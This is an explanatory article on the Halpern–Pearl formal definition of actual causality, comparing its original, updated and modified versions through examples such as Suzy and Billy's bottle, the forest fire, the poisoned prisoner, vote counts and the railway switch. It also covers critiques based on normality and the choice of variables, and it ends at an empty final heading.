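# The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causality and its revisions

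## The problem of actual causes and the equations used to describe it

The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causality is a set of formal conditions under which one particular event counts as a cause of another. Anyone who applies it first writes down equations for how the events depend on each other, and the result holds relative to those equations. Two computer scientists, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Joseph Halpern of Cornell University, developed the definition. Halpern died on 13 February 2026 (Bangs Funeral Home, 2026).

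The definition has three versions, which differ in a single condition. Halpern and Pearl presented the original version in *Causes and Explanations* (2001), at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Hopkins and Pearl then found a case in which it gave a doubtful answer. The updated version followed in 2005, in the journal text of Halpern and Pearl's longer *Causes and Explanations* (2000), which had first circulated as a preprint. Halpern introduced the modified version, this time without Pearl, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

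Actual causation, also called token causation, is a relation between particular events. The claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year is about actual causation, while the claim that smoking causes lung cancer is about general, or type, causation. One can accept the general claim while doubting that smoking made David ill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), some philosophers hold that general claims are just generalisations over particular ones. Halpern and Pearl do not address that dispute. They ask a retrospective question: given all the relevant facts about a scenario, which of them caused the outcome? This question arises when courts assign responsibility and when computer programs have to explain why something happened.

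### The but-for test

Under the standard legal test, an event c caused an event e if e would not have occurred but for c. Such an event c is called a but-for cause. David Hume gave much the same definition in 1748, when he described a cause as an object without which a second "never had existed". The test is sufficient in the most common cases.

The but-for test breaks down in cases of preemption, where one event causes an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where it stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test, although hardly anyone doubts that it was the cause. In a similar example from the legal literature, two fires advance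 on a house and one burns it down before the other arrives. Halpern and Pearl expect many juries to name the earlier fire as the actual cause, even if the later one would certainly have destroyed the house.

The test also fails in cases of overdetermination. Lightning strikes a dry forest, and an arsonist drops a lit match in it. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire. By the but-for test, neither event caused it.

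### Lewis's chains of dependence

The best-known philosophical account built on the but-for idea is David Lewis's. *Causation* (Lewis 1973) treats but-for dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation. Lewis determined what would have happened without c by comparing possible worlds, complete ways things might have gone, by their overall similarity to the actual world. "Had c not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true if some world with neither c nor e is more similar to ours than any world with e but not c. In that case, e causally depends on c. To handle preemption, Lewis defined a causal chain as a finite sequence of actual events, each of which causally depends on the one before it, and counted c as a cause of e if a chain leads from c to e.

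The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) uses an example of two assassins to show how a chain of counterfactual dependence can identify a cause. A takes aim and fires at a dictator; B, who was also taking aim, sees A pull the trigger and holds fire. The death does not depend on A's taking aim, since B would otherwise have fired. But the bullet in mid-flight depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because B has already given up by the time it is in the air. This two-step chain connects A to the death, and no such chain starts from B. The argument needs a rule against reasoning backwards from the absence of the bullet to the conclusion that A never fired and that B therefore did. Lewis defended the rule by arguing that it departs less from actuality to suppose that A's action somehow failed to produce the bullet.

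This device fails in the bottle example because Billy throws his rock anyway. If Suzy's rock vanished in mid-flight, Billy's would still shatter the bottle, so no event between Suzy's throw and the shattering can serve as the middle link. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, called such cases late preemption and conceded that they were a problem for his analysis. He explained that he had ignored them for years because an easy reply seemed available. Without the main cause, the effect would have come a little later, and a later shattering is a different event, so the actual shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. He gave up this reply because it counts too many things as causes. For example, if someone eats a big dinner and then poisoned chocolates, the full stomach slows the poison. If a slightly later death is a different death, the dinner was a cause of the death.

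If chains of dependence are enough for causation, too many events also seem to count as causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the continued walk depends on the ducking, so the boulder counts as a cause of the continued walk. Lewis accepted this consequence, but many philosophers do not.

David Lewis declined to discuss cases of overdetermination because "I lack firm naive opinions about them." The bottle is therefore a stronger test of a theory than the fire. A theory that cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's is plainly wrong, but to match intuition about the fire, it only has to give the lightning and the match equal standing.

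### Causal models

Halpern and Pearl kept the counterfactual idea but replaced Lewis's similarity between worlds with structural equations, which had long been standard in the social sciences. These equations go back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) places his 1921 work at the origin of the field. Pearl introduced the framework that he and Halpern use in 1995, and in 1998 he proposed a definition of actual causation within it, using a construction he called a causal beam. That proposal inspired the 2001 definition.

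Each variable in a causal model represents something that could have gone more than one way, and its values represent the possibilities. For example, ST = 1 if Suzy throws and ST = 0 if she does not. Factors outside the model determine the values of exogenous variables. Every other variable is endogenous and has exactly one equation, which determines its value from the values of other variables. Formally, a model M is a pair (S, F), where S lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the possible values of each variable, and F contains one function for each endogenous variable.

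The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a programming language. The variable on the left takes its value from those on the right, never the reverse. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, then setting U = 2 and Y = 3 makes X equal to 5. The equation cannot be rearranged as Y = X − U, as it could in algebra, because that would make Y depend on X.

A context is a choice of values for all the outside variables. In a model without loops, the context and the equations together determine everything that happens. A model has no loops if its inside variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Solving the equations in that order gives exactly one solution, whereas a model with loops might have several solutions or none. Halpern and Pearl think excluding loops is a minor restriction, since a modeller can use separate variables for separate times and so put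 the events of a story in order.

A gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the remaining idea, intervention. The variables for the gas knob, gas level and flame each range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the variable for how cooked the meat is ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The variables Gas connected, Igniter and Meat on are each 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
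- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

In a context where the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone has pressed the igniter and the meat is on, all three inside variables equal 3. To intervene and set the flame to low, one replaces its equation with Flame = 1 and solves again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because changing the flame affects only what depends on it. Lewis needed a special rule to keep counterfactual reasoning from running backwards from effects to causes, whereas here the form of the equations prevents it.

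M<sub>X←x</sub> is the usual notation for the model M with the equation for X replaced by X = x. The formula [X ← x]φ is true in M in a given context if φ holds in the solution to the equations of M<sub>X←x</sub> in that context. So [Flame ← 1](Meat cooked = 1) is true of the grill in the context just described.

The definition may seem circular, since the equations already contain causal information. Halpern and Pearl reply that they do not aim to reduce causation to anything non-causal. The equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses that knowledge to decide whether arson caused one particular fire. This seems a fair answer, though it means their project is less ambitious than Lewis's, which was to analyse causation itself in terms of counterfactuals.

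### The forest fire

The forest-fire model has three endogenous variables, each with values 0 and 1: L for lightning, MD for the arsonist dropping a match, and FF for the forest fire. Halpern uses one exogenous variable, U, whose value is a pair (i, j). The equations MD = i and L = j set the first two variables, and the context of interest is (1, 1), in which the arsonist drops the match and lightning strikes. The equation for FF depends on which of two versions of the story is being modeled.

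- Either suffices: FF = L or MD
- Both needed: FF = L and MD

In context (1, 1), both models yield L = 1, MD = 1 and FF = 1, so they differ only in what would have happened otherwise. If an intervention sets L to 0 with MD still at 1, the "either suffices" equation gives FF = 1 and the forest still burns, while the "both needed" equation gives FF = 0 and it does not. Setting MD to 0 instead, with L still at 1, gives the same results. The lightning and the match are therefore each but-for causes of the fire in the "both needed" model, but neither is in the "either suffices" model.

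The disjunction "lightning or match" does pass the but-for test in the "either suffices" model, because there would have been no fire without at least one of them. But Halpern and Pearl do not allow disjunctions as causes. They argue that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did.

The three inside variables do not include oxygen or dry wood. A modeller can put these into the context or assume them when writing the equation for FF. Only inside variables can be causes, so oxygen cannot be a cause in this model, which suits most inquiries into forest fires. Halpern and Pearl remark that one might want to make oxygen an inside variable when modelling fires on Mount Everest.

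### The bottle

The simplest model of the bottle has ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's and BS for the shattering, with the equation BS = ST or BT. Apart from the names, this is the same model as the "either suffices" fire. Swapping the two children leaves the equation unchanged, and both throws have the value 1, so no rule that uses only the equations and the values could single out Suzy. The model fits equally well a story in which both rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, and in that story it would be reasonable to call both throws causes.

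The model therefore has to represent what distinguishes the two children's roles. One could give BS three values: 0 if the bottle is intact, 1 if it shatters as a result of Suzy's rock, and 2 if it shatters as a result of Billy's. Halpern and Pearl thought this bordered on cheating, because "as a result of" already names the cause. They preferred to add two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". They compared this to how a lawyer argues that X's shot killed the victim and Y's did not. The lawyer points to something that would have been different if Y's shot had been the lethal one, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

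With ST and BT taking their values from the context, the equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

The middle equation represents Suzy's lead over Billy. One could object that the broken bottle, not Suzy's hit itself, keeps Billy's rock from hitting anything. Halpern and Pearl answered this objection with another model, in which the variables refer to successive times. If Suzy throws, her rock hits and breaks the bottle at time 1, and a rock that Billy throws at time 2 hits only if the bottle is still whole. Their verdict on the two throws did not change, so the simpler equations have remained the usual ones.

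The table gives the value of every variable in the context where both children throw, before and after an intervention that sets ST to 0. The context is the same in both cases, but the intervention replaces the equation for ST with ST = 0, so Suzy does not throw.

| Variable | Equation | Both throw | ST set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | from the context | 1 | 0 |
| BT | from the context | 1 | 1 |
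| SH | ST | 1 | 0 |
| BH | BT and not SH | 0 | 1 |
| BS | SH or BH | 1 | 1 |

The bottle shatters in both columns, so [ST ← 0](BS = 1) is true and Suzy's throw is still not a but-for cause, even with the extra variables. Those variables do show that Billy's rock, which in fact hits nothing, would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown.

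## The three versions of the definition, step by step

Suzy's throw would pass the but-for test if Billy were not also throwing. All three versions of the definition build on this observation by applying the test while fixing some of the other variables at chosen values, called a contingency. The versions differ over which contingencies they allow. They need some limit because Billy's throw also passes the test under the contingency that Suzy does not throw.

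### The shared conditions

Let X stand for one or more inside variables and x for their actual values. In every version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model M and a context u if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in M in context u.
- AC2: φ depends on X under a suitable contingency. Each version spells this out differently.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of variables taken from X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

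AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC3 requires that the cause have no superfluous parts. Without AC3, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. The effect φ can be any combination of events joined by "and", "or" and "not", but a cause can only be a single event or several joined by "and".

In every example Halpern and Pearl tried in 2001, AC3 reduced the cause to a single event. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that this always happens under the original version. Halpern found in 2008 that it does not always happen under the updated version, and causes made up of several events are central to the modified version.

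Most of the difficulty lies in AC2, for others as well as for Halpern and Pearl. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four prominent proposals for AC2, the three described here and one by Sander Beckers, and argues that none of them should be taken as the definition of actual causality.

### The original version

To apply the original AC2, one divides the inside variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and, roughly, the variables that carry its influence to the effect. W contains the variables that the contingency fixes. AC2 holds if there is some such division, some alternative values x′ for X and some values w for W that satisfy both of these:

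- AC2(a): [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ
- AC2(b): [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′

AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. With W set to w, changing X from its actual value to x′ must make the effect disappear. The values in w need not be W's actual values. AC2(b) restricts which contingencies are allowed. With W still set to w, returning X to its actual value must bring the effect back, and the effect must remain even if one also returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values. The contingency and x′ together form a witness.

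In the bottle example, the witness for Suzy puts only BT in W and sets it to 0. If Suzy does not throw either, then SH = 0, BH = 0 and BS = 0, so AC2(a) holds. If she does throw, then SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. These are their actual values, so resetting any of them to its actual value changes nothing. AC2(b) therefore holds too, and Suzy's throw is a cause.

The corresponding test for Billy's throw puts ST in W and sets it to 0. AC2(a) holds again, since the bottle survives if nobody throws. With BT back at 1, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters. But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to shatter when BH is held at its actual value of 0, because Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. In that case Suzy has not thrown and Billy's rock does not hit, so the bottle stays whole and AC2(b) fails.

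Halpern leaves the other contingencies for Billy to the reader, but one argument rules them all out. If the contingency fixes BH or BS, Billy's throw makes no difference to the bottle. If it fixes neither, AC2(a) can hold only if the contingency keeps SH at 0, because otherwise Suzy's rock breaks the bottle. With SH at 0, resetting BH to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle intact, so AC2(b) fails.

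The phrase "every subset" in AC2(b) keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause. If AC2(b) only required a check with all of Z at its actual values, SH and BH would both return to their actual values. With SH at 1, the bottle would shatter, and Billy's throw would count as a cause.

AC2(b) requires that the effect still occur, but it does not require the variables in Z to keep their actual values throughout. Halpern and Pearl use a voting machine to show that requiring this would be too strict. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and the machine records the total. To show that the first vote is a cause, one sets the second to 0. The total is then 1 instead of 2, but the measure still passes. If the total had to stay at 2, neither vote would be a cause.

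In the "either suffices" fire, the contingency MD = 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning, and lightning without a match still burns the forest down. The lightning is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. This argument needs a contingency contrary to fact, since the arsonist did drop the match. Halpern and Pearl had considered allowing only contingencies that keep variables at their actual values, and noticed that AC2(b) would then hold automatically. They decided against it because some causes, like the lightning, would fail the narrower test.

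### The prisoner and the updated version

In Hopkins and Pearl's counterexample, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. The equation for the prisoner's death is D = (A and B) or C. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. C's shot killed the prisoner. Intuitively, A's loading of B's gun was not a cause of the death, because B never fired it.

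Under the original version, however, A = 1 is a cause of D = 1, even though B never fires the gun that A loads. In the contingency B = 1 and C = 0, B shoots and C does not, so the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and survives if A does not. AC2(a) therefore holds. AC2(b) also holds, because there is no variable between A and D to return to its actual value.

The updated version of 2005 keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the other half:

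- Updated AC2(b): [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The effect must now occur even if one imposes only part of the contingency and lets the equations determine the rest of W. In the prisoner example, imposing C = 0 but not B = 1 leaves B at its actual value of 0, so nobody shoots and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. No other contingency works, because D depends on A only when B = 1 and C = 0. So A = 1 is not a cause under the updated version.

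The verdicts on the bottle and the fire stay the same. In both cases the contingency fixes a single variable, so the only new check is the one that leaves this variable alone. That check passes because everything then has its actual value, and the effect occurs.

### The vote and the modified version

The updated version still allows contingencies that never occurred, and this led to further counterexamples. In one from Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated versions, each of A's 17 voters is a cause of the victory, because if seven of A's other voters switched to B, the count would be 10–9 and that voter's choice would decide the result. B's two voters are not causes, because with only two candidates, moving a vote from B to A can never make A lose, so A's victory does not depend on a vote for B under any contingency.

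Now add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes at all. Suppose that eight of A's voters switch to C, and look at one of the people who voted for B:

| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 17 | 2 | 0 | A wins |
| Eight of A's voters switch to C | 9 | 2 | 8 | A wins |
| One of B's voters also switches to C | 9 | 1 | 9 | tie |

Under this contingency, A wins if that person votes for B and fails to win if the person votes for C, so AC2(a) holds. The updated AC2(b) also holds, because A's lead grows if any of the eight go back to A. The definition therefore counts B's voters as causes of A's victory because C, who had no support, was on the ballot. This has some logic, since a vote for B is a vote that C did not get, but C had no chance of winning.

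By 2015, researchers had two ways of dealing with such cases: adding variables to the model, or excluding contingencies that are too abnormal. Halpern did not find these always satisfactory and changed AC2 instead. The modified version has a single clause:

- Modified AC2: there is a set W of inside variables, with actual values w*, and there are alternative values x′ for X such that [X ← x′, W ← w*] not φ

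One may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. AC2(b) is no longer necessary, because if X and W are all at their actual values, everything else is too, and the effect occurs. Halpern's motivation is the way people argue about the bottle. To show that Suzy and not Billy broke it, they point out that her rock hit it and his did not, rather than describe what would have happened if Billy had stayed at home.

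For Suzy, one freezes BH at 0 and sets ST to 0. Neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. It is physically odd for Billy's well-aimed rock to fail to hit an intact bottle, but 0 is the value BH actually had. For Billy, SH is actually 1, and it stays 1 when BT is set to 0, whichever other variables are frozen at their actual values. The bottle still shatters, so his throw is not a cause.

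In the prisoner example, the prisoner would have lived without C's shot, so C = 1 is a but-for cause. A = 1 is not a cause, because C shoots whether or not A loads the other gun, and the definition does not allow setting C to 0.

The modified version does change the verdict on the "either suffices" fire. To show that the lightning is a cause by itself, one would have to suppose that the arsonist did not drop the match, which the modified version does not allow. Setting both L and MD to 0 prevents the fire, but setting only one of them to 0 does not. So the cause is the pair, "lightning and match", and each event is only part of a cause. In the "both needed" fire, each event is a but-for cause and therefore a cause by itself under all three versions. The modified version thus distinguishes the two fires, while the original and updated versions do not. Halpern considers this distinction arguably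 an advantage, but grants that calling the lightning a cause by itself is arguably an advantage too. He suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense.

A more detailed model can turn these parts back into causes. Such a model might have separate variables for whether the forest burned through lightning alone, through the match alone, or through both. The forest actually burned through both, so the variable for "match alone" is 0. If we hold that variable at 0 and remove the lightning, the forest does not burn, so the lightning is a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that a modeller who includes such variables evidently cares how the fire came about, and the lightning did make a difference to that.

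In the vote, no single ballot could have changed the result, so none is a cause by itself. A would still have won 10–9 if seven of its voters had switched to B, but would have lost 9–10 if eight had. Any eight of A's voters therefore form a cause, and each of the 17 is part of one. Halpern gives the number as 10, but a set of 10 is not minimal and so fails AC3. B's voters are not part of any cause, with or without the third candidate. If fewer than eight of A's voters switch, A keeps its majority whatever B's voters do, and if eight switch to B, A loses without any change in B's voters.

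| Example | Event | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Bottle | Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| Fire, both needed | lightning | cause | cause | cause |
| Fire, either suffices | lightning | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Prisoner | C's shot | cause | cause | cause |
| Prisoner | A loads B's gun | cause | no | no |
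| Vote, 17–2–0 | a vote for A | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Vote, 17–2–0 | a vote for B | cause | cause | no |

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had already used the idea of freezing variables at their actual values in 2001, in a definition that picks one path from cause to effect and freezes everything off that path. Halpern gives a small model in which this definition misses a cause. In the model, A = 1, B = A, C = A and D = B or C. D would be 0 if A were 0, so A = 1 is a but-for cause of D = 1. But picking the path through B requires freezing C at 1, which keeps D at 1 even when A is set to 0, and the path through C fails in the same way. The modified version allows freezing no variables, so it counts A = 1 as a cause.

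### How the versions are related

If changing X alone would have prevented the effect, X = x is a but-for cause. It is also a cause under all three versions, because the empty contingency is enough to satisfy AC2.

Beyond that, the modified version is the strictest. Halpern proved that if X = x is part of a cause under the modified version, then it is a cause by itself under the original and updated versions. The proof treats the other parts of the cause as a contingency. In the "either suffices" fire, the lightning and match together are the cause under the modified version. To show that the lightning is a cause under the older versions, we put the match in W and set it to 0. AC2(a) then holds because changing both events prevents the fire.

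AC2(b) follows from minimality. Suppose it failed, so that there was no fire even with the lightning back in place, perhaps after returning some other variables to their actual values. Then changing the match alone, with the lightning and those other variables frozen, would have prevented the fire. The match would have been a cause by itself, so the pair would not have been minimal. The same reasoning works for causes with more parts and for the updated AC2(b). *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates the theorem for fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures combine into a system failure.

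The converse is false, because B's voters in the 17–2–0 election are causes under the original and updated versions but not even parts of causes under the modified version.

### But-for dependence given a fact

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use an example about loans to defend freezing some variables and not others, which can look like a trick for getting the right answer about Suzy. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a lender's decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Someone might accept the effect through salary but object to the effect through perceived reliability. Freezing perceived reliability at its actual value isolates the effect through salary, which is a natural thing to want to know.

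They then restate the modified version without equations. An event c is a cause of an event e if:

- AC1′: c and e both happened.
- AC2′: there is some true fact f such that, if c had not happened and f had still been true, e would not have happened.
- AC3′: no logically weaker statement than c, among those permitted, also satisfies AC2′.

For Suzy's throw, f is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The corresponding statement for Billy's throw, that Suzy's rock did not hit, is false, so it cannot serve as f. Halpern and Pass prove that in causal models these conditions are equivalent to the modified version if f must be a conjunction of statements giving the values of variables.

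The new form applies wherever counterfactuals have a meaning, including in Lewis's possible worlds, and it puts fewer restrictions on c and e. The disjunction "lightning or match", which Halpern and Pearl had not allowed as a cause, satisfies AC2′ in the fire example where either suffices. Causes can also be beliefs, such as Alice's belief that a vaccine works, or counterfactual statements, which some definitions of computer security require.

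The conditions also allow backtracking, in which earlier circumstances would have been different if an event had not happened. If, in the closest world where Billy does not throw, the circumstances are different and Suzy does not throw either, then the bottle survives in that world and Billy's throw is a cause. We can exclude such reasoning by requiring f to include the actual context.

What counts as a cause now depends on which facts may serve as f. Without limits, any event that happened would be a cause of any other. Take the fact "Billy threw or the bottle did not shatter", which is true because Billy threw. If he had not thrown and this had still been true, the bottle could not have shattered, so his throw would count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl had raised the same objection in 2005 against the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who also defined causes by holding a fact fixed. Yablo's answer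 was that the fact must be a natural one, but Halpern and Pearl complained that nobody had made naturalness precise. Halpern and Pass have precise limits that reproduce the modified version, and they are still investigating the effects of other limits.

In Lewis's framework, Halpern and Pass's proof of agreement needs one extra kind of fact, that X had either its actual value or one particular alternative. In their example of its effect, Bob is in a room with a bomb that a 100-digit code would disarm. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified version, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code instead. Without the extra kind of fact, the answer depends on what he would have entered had he stayed, so his running away is a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise. Halpern and Pass think this is arguably the better answer. If the code had only one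 digit and Bob could have tried every digit, they think the modified version is arguably right.

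## Disputed verdicts and the replies to them

### The antidote

Christopher Hitchcock published the following case in 2007, adapting an example by the philosopher Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but loses his nerve and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, which would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

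Let A = 1 if the assassin withholds the poison, B = 1 if the bodyguard puts the antidote in, and VS = 1 if the victim survives. The equation is VS = A or B, and all three variables have the value 1. Apart from the variable names, this model is identical to that of the "either suffices" forest fire. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) conclude that a definition that uses only the equations and the values must treat the antidote the same way as the lightning. Ned Hall had already made this point with a different example.

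In one disputed case, an assassin does not poison the victim's coffee, but the victim is given an antidote anyway and survives. The original and updated versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because survival depends on it under the contingency that the assassin poisons the coffee. The modified version excludes that contingency. But the victim would have died if the assassin had poisoned the coffee and no antidote had been given, and neither change alone would have been fatal. The assassin's refraining from poisoning the coffee and the antidote are therefore a cause together, and the antidote is part of that cause. Halpern thinks this is not so unreasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ. He also suggests that ordinary talk of causes often refers to parts of causes, so the modified version improves little on the older ones here.

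One reply is to add a variable. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses PN for "the antidote neutralises poison", with these equations:

- PN = B and not A
- VS = A or PN

There was no poison to neutralise, so PN's actual value is 0. If the coffee is poisoned and PN is held at 0, the victim dies despite the antidote, so the antidote fails the original and updated tests for the same reason as Billy's throw. The result also holds under the modified version, which came after Halpern's paper. Holding PN at 0 makes A = 1 a cause by itself, so the pair is no longer minimal and the antidote is not part of any cause.

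This seems the right diagnosis of the coffee case, where intuition depends on whether the antidote did anything. However, nobody has proved that a suitable variable always exists, which is partly why Halpern keeps a second reply that appeals to normality.

### Normality

A world here is an assignment of a value to every inside variable. Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by how normal they are and add to AC2 the condition that the world described by the witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. They take the idea from the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they change exceptional features of the situation rather than routine ones. If someone leaves work at the usual 5:30 and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, people blame the traffic, not the failure to leave at 5:20.

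The witness for the antidote is a world with poison in the coffee and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that this world is less normal than the actual one, but their ranks don't support that conclusion. They give rank 0 to worlds with neither substance, rank 1 to worlds with one and rank 2 to worlds with both, where a higher rank means less normal. The witness and the actual world each contain exactly one substance, so both have rank 1 and the condition permits the witness. Their conclusion requires the further assumption that poison is more abnormal than antidote. Halpern's 2015 treatment uses a ranking in which some worlds are incomparable. If the witness and the actual world are incomparable, the witness is not "at least as normal" as the actual world, so the condition rules it out.

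Appeals to normality work better in a hospital example. Billy is ill, and his assigned doctor forgets to treat him. Any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have treated him, so if only the equations count, their inaction is also a cause of his continued illness. When normality is considered, only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause, because a world in which that doctor treats Billy is more normal than the actual one, while a world in which an unassigned doctor steps in is less normal.

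In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock also argue that people who agree on the equations can still disagree about causes because they rank the normality of worlds differently. An experiment by Knobe and Fraser supports the influence of norms. They told subjects about a department whose policy let administrative assistants, but not professors, take pens. Subjects were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's.

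Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge the worry that a modeller can now defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. They reply that one can argue about rankings by appealing to statistics, morality, institutional rules or the proper functioning of organs and machines.

In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour argue, more damagingly, that taking normality into account gives the wrong verdict on the bottle. Under the modified version, the witness for Suzy's throw is a world in which Billy's well-aimed rock fails to hit an intact bottle, and that world is less normal than the actual one. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, and the two throws together become the cause. Halpern had noticed the problem and replied that such a world "does not seem so abnormal". Rosenberg and Glymour think he assumed what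 he needed, especially since he was willing to say much the same of a rock-throwing machine.

The original and updated versions avoid this difficulty because they can use a world in which neither child throws. The charge seems sound against the modified version, since Halpern rejects other witnesses for a similar fault. In a variant of the coffee story, the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the victim dies if the antidote is removed while the poison is held fixed. Halpern excludes that witness because an assassin who poisons the coffee without the antidote contradicts the story. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already proposed stipulating, for a case of this kind, that the poisoner does not normally add poison without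 the antidote. But Billy's missing an intact bottle also contradicts the rock-throwing story. One could reply that rock-throwers sometimes miss, but then whether Suzy broke the bottle depends on how often throwers like Billy miss.

Routine events also pose a problem for the normality condition. A gardener who waters the plants every day keeps them alive, but a world in which she neglects them is less normal, so the condition implies that the watering was not a cause. Halpern responded with graded causation, which ranks candidate causes by how normal their witnesses are. Rosenberg and Glymour distinguish four basic normality conditions in the book and argue that none of them gives a satisfactory verdict on the bottle.

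### The railway switch

In one of Hall's examples, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. Most people deny that the flip caused the arrival.

Let F = 1 if the engineer flips the switch and A = 1 if the train arrives. There are at least three ways to represent the tracks:

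- One track variable: T = F, and A = 1 whatever the value of T.
- Separate track variables: RT = F, LT = not F, and A = RT or LT. RT and LT are 1 if the train takes the right or left track.
- Blockage variables: RB and LB are 1 if the right or left track is blocked, and A = 1 if the track that the switch selects is clear.

With one track variable, the flip is not a cause, because no contingency makes the train's arrival depend on it. With separate track variables, the flip is a cause under all three versions. If LT is held at its actual value of 0 (the train does not take the left track) and F is set to 0 (no flip), the train takes neither track and does not arrive. With blockage variables, the flip is a cause under the older versions, because they allow a contingency in which the left track is blocked. It is not a cause under the modified version, which only allows variables to be held at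 their actual values, since the left track was clear.

| Model | Effect | Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One track variable | arrival | no | no |
| Separate track variables | arrival | cause | cause |
| Blockage variables, both tracks clear | arrival | cause | no |
| Blockage variables, both tracks blocked | non-arrival | cause | no |

The last row is a case that Schumacher raised in 2014. It is a problem for the older versions because normality does not help them. In the witness, the left track is clear, which is more normal than the actual blockage.

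Halpern and Hitchcock object to the separate track variables because a modeller should be able to set different variables independently, and a train cannot be on both tracks at once. More generally, they hold that the equations are objective once the variables are chosen, but that the choice of variables and judgments of actual causation are partly subjective. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may cite the road design, a sociologist the nearby pub and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable and reflects a different choice of variables, though a modeller must still defend that choice, as one would in court.

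Gallow's theory in *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes the stronger demand that a verdict stay the same when one removes an inessential variable from a model. In the switch example, one can eliminate LT from the model with separate track variables by substituting its equation into the one for A. This leaves RT = F and A = RT or not F. If F is 0, the train now arrives whatever RT is, so the flip is no longer a cause under any of the three versions. If LT is inessential in Gallow's sense, the Halpern–Pearl definition does not meet the demand.

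Halpern proved that adding variables to a model can repeatedly reverse a verdict. Suppose that A = 1 and B = 1 are unrelated events. Add a variable X whose actual value is 1, and let B be 0 only if A and X are both 0. The relations among the original variables don't change, since X stays at 1 unless someone intervenes on it. But when X is set to 0, B depends on A, so A = 1 becomes a cause of B = 1 under the updated version and part of a cause under the modified version. A further variable can cancel the effect of X, another can restore it, and the updated version's verdict can keep alternating without limit as variables are added.

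Halpern again appeals to normality. If a world becomes less normal than the actual one whenever the new variables depart from their equations, adding those variables cannot turn a single event that was not a cause into a cause. He admits this is a strong assumption but argues that it is often reasonable, because people tend to overlook a variable precisely when it has its expected value.

The appeal to subjectivity works well for the car crash, where the experts have different interests, and for the bottle, where the extra variables record that Suzy's rock arrived first. It is less convincing for the switch, where the verdict depends entirely on the possibility that the train takes neither track. The separate track variables add that possibility but no new information about what happened.

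### The obedient gang

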